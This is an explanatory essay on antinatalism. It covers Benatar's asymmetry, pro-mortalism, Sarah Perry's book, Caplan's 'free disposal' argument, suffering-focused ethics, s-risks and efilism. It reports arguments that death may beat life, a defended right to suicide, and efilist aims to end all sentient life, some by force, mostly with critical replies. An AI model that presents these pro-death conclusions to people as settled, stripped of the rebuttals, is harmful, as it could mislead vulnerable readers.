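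Benatar thinks his handling of these problems counts in favour of antinatalism. *Anti-natalism is incompatible with Theory X* (Yoshizawa 2024) disputes this. Theory X was Parfit's name for the theory he hoped would solve all of these problems. Yoshizawa's main objection is that Benatar's view draws the line between wrong and permissible procreation in the wrong place. In the girl's case, most people want to know why she should have a child later and not now, and a theory that condemns both choices doesn't capture that. Benatar could add that waiting does less harm, but someone who doesn't already accept his conclusion has little reason to see his answer as a solution.

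### From a harm to a wrong

Even if being born always harms people, it doesn't follow that having children is always wrong. Parents who move to another city for work may leave a child slightly worse off without wronging the child. As *David Benatarʼs Argument from Asymmetry* points out, the asymmetry leaves open whether the harm of being born is minor or grave. Benatar therefore adds the quality-of-life argument, which is meant to show that "even the best lives are very bad".

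Most people rate their own lives more highly than Benatar does, and he tries to explain why they are mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises three biases he describes. Under the Pollyanna principle, people remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and expect the future to go better than it will. People also adapt to misfortune by lowering their expectations, so they may report feeling as well as before although their situation hasn't improved. And they often rate their lives by comparison with other people's, which is a poor measure of how good any of those lives are. Benatar adds that prospective parents can't know that their child will escape the worst harms, and he likens procreation to Russian roulette.

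These biases give people a reason to lower their estimates, but not necessarily below zero. If someone rates her life at +60 and optimism accounts for 20 of those points, her life is still at +40. Klampfer (2024), in *Miserable, Meaningless Lives and Unwelcome Deaths*, notes that several critics have objected in this way that showing lives are worse than we think is much easier than showing they are bad overall. The philosopher David DeGrazia argues that the fact that people are glad to be alive is some evidence that their lives are good. Elizabeth Harman adds that goods such as loving relationships can easily outweigh hunger and tiredness, which Benatar counts among life's harms.

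Benatar also thinks we should hold human lives to a very high standard, judging them from the point of view of the universe rather than by what humans can reasonably expect. Klampfer compares this to belittling Eliud Kipchoge's sub-two-hour marathon because a camel could run it in about one hour. A life can fall far short of the best imaginable life and still contain much more good than bad.

But if Benatar is right that almost every life contains more bad than good, he does not need the disputed step from the asymmetry, because such lives fail both of Draper's standards. Draper, a self-described optimist, worries that Benatar may be right that optimists misjudge how good life is.

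### Does it follow that death is usually better than life?

Such a bleak view of life brings back the question of pro-mortalism. The asymmetry alone doesn't imply it, because death can deprive existing people of pleasure. The difficulty comes from the quality-of-life argument, because if most people's futures hold more bad than good, death would seem to spare them something bad.

Benatar denies that people would therefore be better off dead, since death both deprives and annihilates them. Klampfer quotes his summary: "Life is bad, but so is death." Benatar thinks annihilation is very bad even when a person's future holds too little good to be worthwhile overall.

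Leak accepts both of these ideas about why death is bad and argues that they don't help. We determine whether death deprives someone by comparing the future the person would have had with no future at all. If that future would be worth −100 overall, death is not a net deprivation, even though the person loses some good things. On Benatar's account of human life, most futures are bad overall.

Benatar allows that a cheerful outlook can make a life better. In an example from Leak, optimism worth 30 units raises the value of a person's future from −20 to +10, so death would be bad for that person. But Benatar says lives are very bad, not slightly bad, so optimism would rarely be enough. Leak thinks at most a few unusually fortunate and cheerful people in their prime would be better off living on, and only slightly.

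Leak also doubts that annihilation changes the result. The loss of a person's memories, values and hopes already seems to be part of what death deprives them of. Benatar compares death to destroying a great painting that is damaged beyond repair, which is regrettable even if it is better than leaving the painting damaged. But destroying it is then still the better option.

The best evidence that annihilation is a separate harm is the philosopher Frances Kamm's case of Limbo Man, who can either live an ordinary life or pause it with a long coma and live the rest afterwards. The coma neither adds to his experiences nor takes any away, but he chooses it to put off the end. Leak replies that this may show only that he fears death. If he could instead have a life that contained slightly more good but ended sooner, it would be sensible to choose that life, which suggests that delaying annihilation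 matters less than what his life contains.

This is a strong reply, though a defender of Benatar could still insist that annihilation is worse than Leak allows. But everyone is annihilated eventually, so annihilation gives people a reason to live longer only if postponing it is valuable. If Benatar's pessimism is right, postponing it would have to be valuable enough to outweigh extra years of life that are bad overall.

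Matti Häyry (2026) defends the consistency of Benatar's position, which he calls bipolar pessimism. If life is bad and death is bad, the only way to avoid both is never to come into existence. Häyry thinks this works for humans but becomes confusing when Benatar extends it to all sentient beings, because we then have to weigh pleasures and pains to decide when a death is worse than a life. He is right that life and death can both be bad without contradiction, but that doesn't answer Leak's question of which is worse.

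Leak's conclusion is only about what is good for the person who dies. It leaves out the effects on others and the person's right to go on living, so it doesn't establish what anyone should do. If Leak is right, anyone who is confident that death is bad for most people also has a reason to reject Benatar's account of how bad those people's lives are.

Benatar could avoid the problem by giving up his claim that the bad outweighs the good in almost every life. A life with 1,200 units of pleasure and 1,000 of pain, spread evenly over the years, would be worth continuing, because death at any point would take away more good than bad. If the asymmetry argument works, starting that life would still be a harm, and perhaps a serious one, because it contains so much pain. But without that claim, his antinatalism would depend entirely on the step that Draper, Mogensen and Piller reject.

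## How have Sarah Perry and suffering-focused writers used the argument?

Sarah Perry, a blogger, wrote *Every Cradle Is a Grave* (2014) to bring antinatalism to people who don't read academic philosophy. She argues mostly from psychology and economics. In her introduction, which Cultured Vultures' *BOOK REVIEW* quotes, she says she will argue that all life capable of having experiences is very bad, and that it is "very immoral" to have babies. She also defends a right to suicide, and gives it more pages than procreation.

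Perry mentions Benatar, but most of her case against having children doesn't need his basic asymmetry. It depends on consent and on risk.

### Consent and risk

Perry doesn't object to a medical student putting up with years of misery for the sake of a career. Odd Things Considered's *Every Cradle Is a Grave by Sarah Perry* quotes her as writing that when people decide for themselves, "there is no moral problem with trading off suffering for pleasure or meaning". But she doubts that we have any right to make that trade for somebody else, as parents do for a child who had no say.

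The philosopher Seana Shiffrin had given this idea a more careful form in 1999. Nintil's *Pollyanna uber alles*, a critique of antinatalism, reproduces Benatar's account of her argument. We may break an unconscious person's arm if that is the only way to save their life. We may not break it to give them a better memory or twenty extra IQ points, even if the benefit is larger than the harm. Creating a child resembles the second case, because nobody is in danger beforehand. Shiffrin also gives four reasons why we can't simply presume that the child would agree:

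1. The child loses nothing if we don't create it.
2. The harms of existence may be severe.
3. Nobody can escape those harms without considerable cost.
4. The presumption takes no account of the child's own values or attitude to risk.

Shiffrin can grant that the Lucky Child benefits enormously from existing, which Benatar can't, so most of the objections to Benatar's four claims don't apply to her argument. But her comparison works best when the harm is serious. Pricking an unconscious person's finger to improve their memory seems much less objectionable than breaking their arm, and the Lucky Child's 100 units of pain are more like the pinprick. Shiffrin doesn't claim that procreation is always wrong.

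Perry's argument from risk is simpler. She holds that it is reckless to risk creating someone who will experience life as a burden, according to a 2023 blog response that borrows the title of her book, *Every Cradle is a Grave*. The blogger tries to measure this risk with American surveys that asked a few hundred people whether they enjoyed life. He estimates that about 2% at least slightly disagreed. This is a rough figure, since a person can fail to enjoy life without finding it a burden.

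Whether a 2% risk is enough depends on what we say about the other 98%. If their happiness counts in favour of creating them, most people would think the gamble reasonable. Perry could use Benatar's claim 4 here, since it would explain why their happiness doesn't count. The programmer David MacIver, in *Book Review*, complains that the book reads like a cost-benefit analysis "without the benefit analysis part". He adds that Perry rejects weighing costs against benefits here but only sketches an argument for rejecting it. MacIver plans never to have children and respects antinatalists, but the book left him less sympathetic to their view.

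### Caplan's "free disposal" argument

Perry begins the book with an argument by the economist Bryan Caplan. In a 2007 post, reprinted in Bet On It's *Free Disposal*, Caplan asks how we could know that people benefit from being born when we can't observe those who never were. He answers that this may be the easiest such inference in the world, because life is a good with free or nearly free "disposal". People who dislike life can end it, but hardly anyone does, so he concludes that nearly everyone must prefer existing.

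The economist Greg Mankiw replied in the comments on Econlib (2007) that Caplan was equating never being born with being born and then dying by suicide. Benatar makes the same point when he distinguishes lives worth starting from lives worth continuing.

Perry replies that leaving life is hard because suicide is frightening and devastates the people left behind. In another passage quoted by Odd Things Considered, she describes much of the burden of suicide as "social and empathetic". If a good is very hard to get rid of, the fact that people keep it is weak evidence of how much they value it.

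She is right about that, but her reply only removes a piece of evidence that life is good, without adding any that it is bad. Most people who survive a suicide attempt don't later die by suicide, which suggests that even a strong wish to die often passes and is a poor guide to the value of a whole life. When Caplan repeated his argument in 2011, a commenter similarly described suicide as bad judgment on a very bad day. Perry, under her blogging name "Sister Y", answered that anyone who explains suicides away like this can't also treat their rarity as a considered judgment in favour of life. That seems correct, so suicide rates don't help either side much.

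Caplan made two other arguments in 2011. The first is that almost everyone says they are glad to be alive. Perry answers that evolution gave people an illusory sense of meaning, which keeps them going whether or not life is good for them. Her answer has the same weakness as Benatar's appeal to optimism, because a bias towards liking life doesn't show that life is bad. Caplan's second argument is that we may create people who would have consented, just as a Good Samaritan may save an unconscious stranger. Perry's side has the better reply here, because the stranger may lose a great deal if nobody helps, while a child who is never conceived loses nothing.

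### Suffering-focused ethics without Benatar

Perry and Benatar both conclude that people should stop having children, but many others who put suffering first do not. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give reducing suffering priority over other aims. Most of these views allow that other things matter too, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016). The Center, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering in the future, offers four intuitions in support of such views and lists Benatar under only one of them, the idea that making people happy matters more than making happy people.

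Another intuition is that nothing can make up for the worst suffering. The Center asks whether you would accept a week of the worst possible torture if forty years of bliss followed. Someone who would accept this might still hesitate to impose it on others. A different intuition is that happiness has diminishing returns. Once a happy civilisation is very large, making it larger seems less important, but each additional miserable person seems as bad as the last.

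The remaining intuition is that happiness is the absence of suffering, a view called tranquilism. In one thought experiment, 1,000 Buddhist monks are meditating in perfect contentment. You can't stop their temple from collapsing in ten minutes and killing them all, but you could release a harmless gas that would make them euphoric until then. The Center thinks this would be nice but not important. Benatar would presumably give the euphoria more weight, because the monks exist and can be deprived of it. Tranquilists go well beyond claim 4, because they think absent pleasure isn't bad even for existing people, as long as they don't crave it.

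Another difference is that Benatar's basic asymmetry compares the value of two outcomes for one individual, while many suffering-focused views rank outcomes by adding up what happens to everyone. Under strict negative utilitarianism, for example, the best outcome is the one with the least suffering, and happiness has no weight.

Suppose we can leave a planet empty or fill it with 1,000 Lucky Children, who will have 1 billion units of pleasure and 100,000 of pain between them. Now suppose their lives would also prevent 200,000 units of suffering elsewhere, perhaps because the children develop a new medicine.

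| View | Value of creating the children | Value if they also prevent 200,000 units of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Total view (pleasure minus pain) | +999,900,000 | +1,000,100,000 |
| Suffering counts ten times as much | +999,000,000 | +1,001,000,000 |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | −100,000 | +100,000 |
| Benatar's asymmetry | Each child is harmed | Each child is still harmed |

Weighting suffering tenfold makes almost no difference here, because the weight would have to exceed 10,000 for the empty planet to be better on this view. So a person can be strongly suffering-focused and still welcome the Lucky Children.

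The negative utilitarian favors creating the children if they would prevent more suffering than they experience. Benatar would still say that existence harms them, because preventing suffering in others doesn't change that. He might allow their creation anyway, since he accepts that benefits to others can outweigh a small harm to the person created. But he would have to justify that harm, whereas the negative utilitarian considers only the reduction in total suffering.

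The Center on Long-Term Risk has its own case, in which you have time to visit only one of two planets. One is empty, and you could create 1,000,000 happy beings there. The other holds 1,000 beings who lead miserable lives, and you could give them the means to live happily. Many people would help the 1,000. The Center adds that if we could keep 1,000 existing beings happy only by creating 1,000,000 miserable ones, most people would let the 1,000 become miserable. We seem to care about misery whether or not its victims exist yet, but about happiness mainly for those who already exist.

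This is good evidence that people give suffering priority, but weaker evidence for claim 4. Someone who thinks creating happy beings is good but less urgent than relieving misery would fly to the same planet. The Center also notes that most people wouldn't want a theory on which adding almost perfectly happy beings makes a happy world worse. The Lucky Children are almost perfectly happy, so common opinion is against Benatar on this point.

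The Center recommends that readers remain uncertain between plausible moral views and cooperate with people who hold different ones.

### Do happy lives add value?

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), argues that it is good to create people with sufficiently happy lives. One of his arguments resembles Brown's case of Jemima. A couple could have a child with migraines, a child without them, or no child. If adding a happy person is always neutral, it shouldn't matter which child they have.

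A negative utilitarian can answer that the migraines make one option worse, and that even the healthier child's life adds some suffering.

MacAskill also cites research by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues, who found that people generally think creating a new happy person is good. Magnus Vinding, a Danish philosopher who writes on suffering-focused ethics, replied in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* (2022). He complained that MacAskill gave too little attention to views that treat happiness and suffering asymmetrically. He also pointed out that people in the same research thought a population needed considerably more happiness than suffering to be good overall, even when the two were equally intense.

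Together, the two findings fit neither side's theory very well. They suggest that most people value new happy lives and also give suffering extra weight, much like the tenfold view in the planet example. They count against Benatar's suspicion that most people accept his asymmetry until they see what it implies. Vinding can still say that majority opinion doesn't settle the matter, but then he can't rely on it much to support his own view.

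*The Gift of Life*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes creating someone with a good life as a generous gift that nobody has to give. If this is right, having no duty to create happy people doesn't show that their happiness has no value. The comparison explains Benatar's judgment about duties, but not why it seems odd to have a child for the child's own sake, since people usually give presents for the recipient's sake.

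### Why s-risk researchers don't aim for an empty future

Benatar's verdict on the Lucky Child extends to whole futures and implies that even an almost entirely happy future is worse for the people in it than an empty one. Strict negative utilitarianism also implies that no future could be better than an empty one.

S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, for example if a civilisation spreads through space and creates vast numbers of suffering digital minds. Most people who worry about s-risks try to make the worst futures less likely rather than seek human extinction.

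Part of the reason is that futures differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. In an invented example, a mostly happy future contains 1 million units of suffering and a terrible one contains 1 trillion. Lowering the chance of the terrible future by one in a thousand prevents an expected 1 billion units, a thousand times as much as replacing the happy future with an empty one. The asymmetry implies that both populated futures are worse than nothing for the people in them, but that isn't enough to decide which one to work on.

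Human extinction also wouldn't end suffering. Wild animals would go on suffering, and nobody would be left to help them. If there are other civilisations in space, some may cause suffering that humans could have prevented.

The other reasons are moral and practical. Nearly everyone opposes extinction, and a movement that worked towards it would make enemies of people who would otherwise help prevent torture or extreme misery. The Center on Long-Term Risk says its activism should be "strategically smart, non-violent and cooperative", so that people with different values can avoid pointless conflict. Anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously must also consider that happy lives might be very valuable.

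These reasons are fairly convincing, but they depend partly on facts. If extinction were painless, certain and complete, and no life existed elsewhere, a strict negative utilitarian would have little reason to oppose it. Someone who also gives weight to rights, or to the value of happy lives, would have much more reason to oppose it.

Vinding applies similar reasoning to antinatalism in *Antinatalism and Reducing Suffering* (2021). He thinks it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best way to reduce suffering for all sentient beings turned out to be persuading humans to have fewer children. Human births are only a small part of the problem, since most sentient beings aren't human. Antinatalist advocacy might also backfire, because the people it persuades are likely to care unusually strongly about suffering, and they may have less influence on later generations if they have no children.

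That last effect is uncertain, because people pass on their values through writing and friendship as well as through their children. But Vinding's main point doesn't depend on it. Even if creating a person is always a harm, campaigning against it could still be a worse use of time than, say, improving the treatment of farmed animals.

### Extinction and efilism

Efilism, named after "life" spelled backwards, is a movement that wants all sentient life to end, including animal life. It grew up mainly online, and some of its supporters would use force to achieve this. Perry's book may come close to endorsing the same goal. A reader commenting on the Odd Things Considered review says that near the end of the book Perry advocates human intervention to end all conscious life. The reader found this arrogant, and also impractical because it could not be completed even on Earth, let alone in the rest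 of the universe.

Philosophers have long used the idea against negative utilitarianism. In 1958 R. N. Smart pointed out that, on this theory, a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do so. Simon Knutsson has replied that the total view faces a similar objection, because it would justify killing everyone if happier beings could take their place. His reply makes negative utilitarianism look less bad by comparison, but it doesn't make Smart's conclusion easier to accept.

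Benatar agrees with efilists that a world without sentient life would be better, but he rejects killing as a means. In *Better Never to Have Been* he distinguishes extinction by killing from extinction by ceasing to reproduce. Killing people cuts their lives short against their will, so he wants humans to die out by choosing not to have children. He admits that this would be hard on the last generation, who would grow old with nobody younger to look after them, and he considers whether this hardship might justify having some children while the population shrinks.
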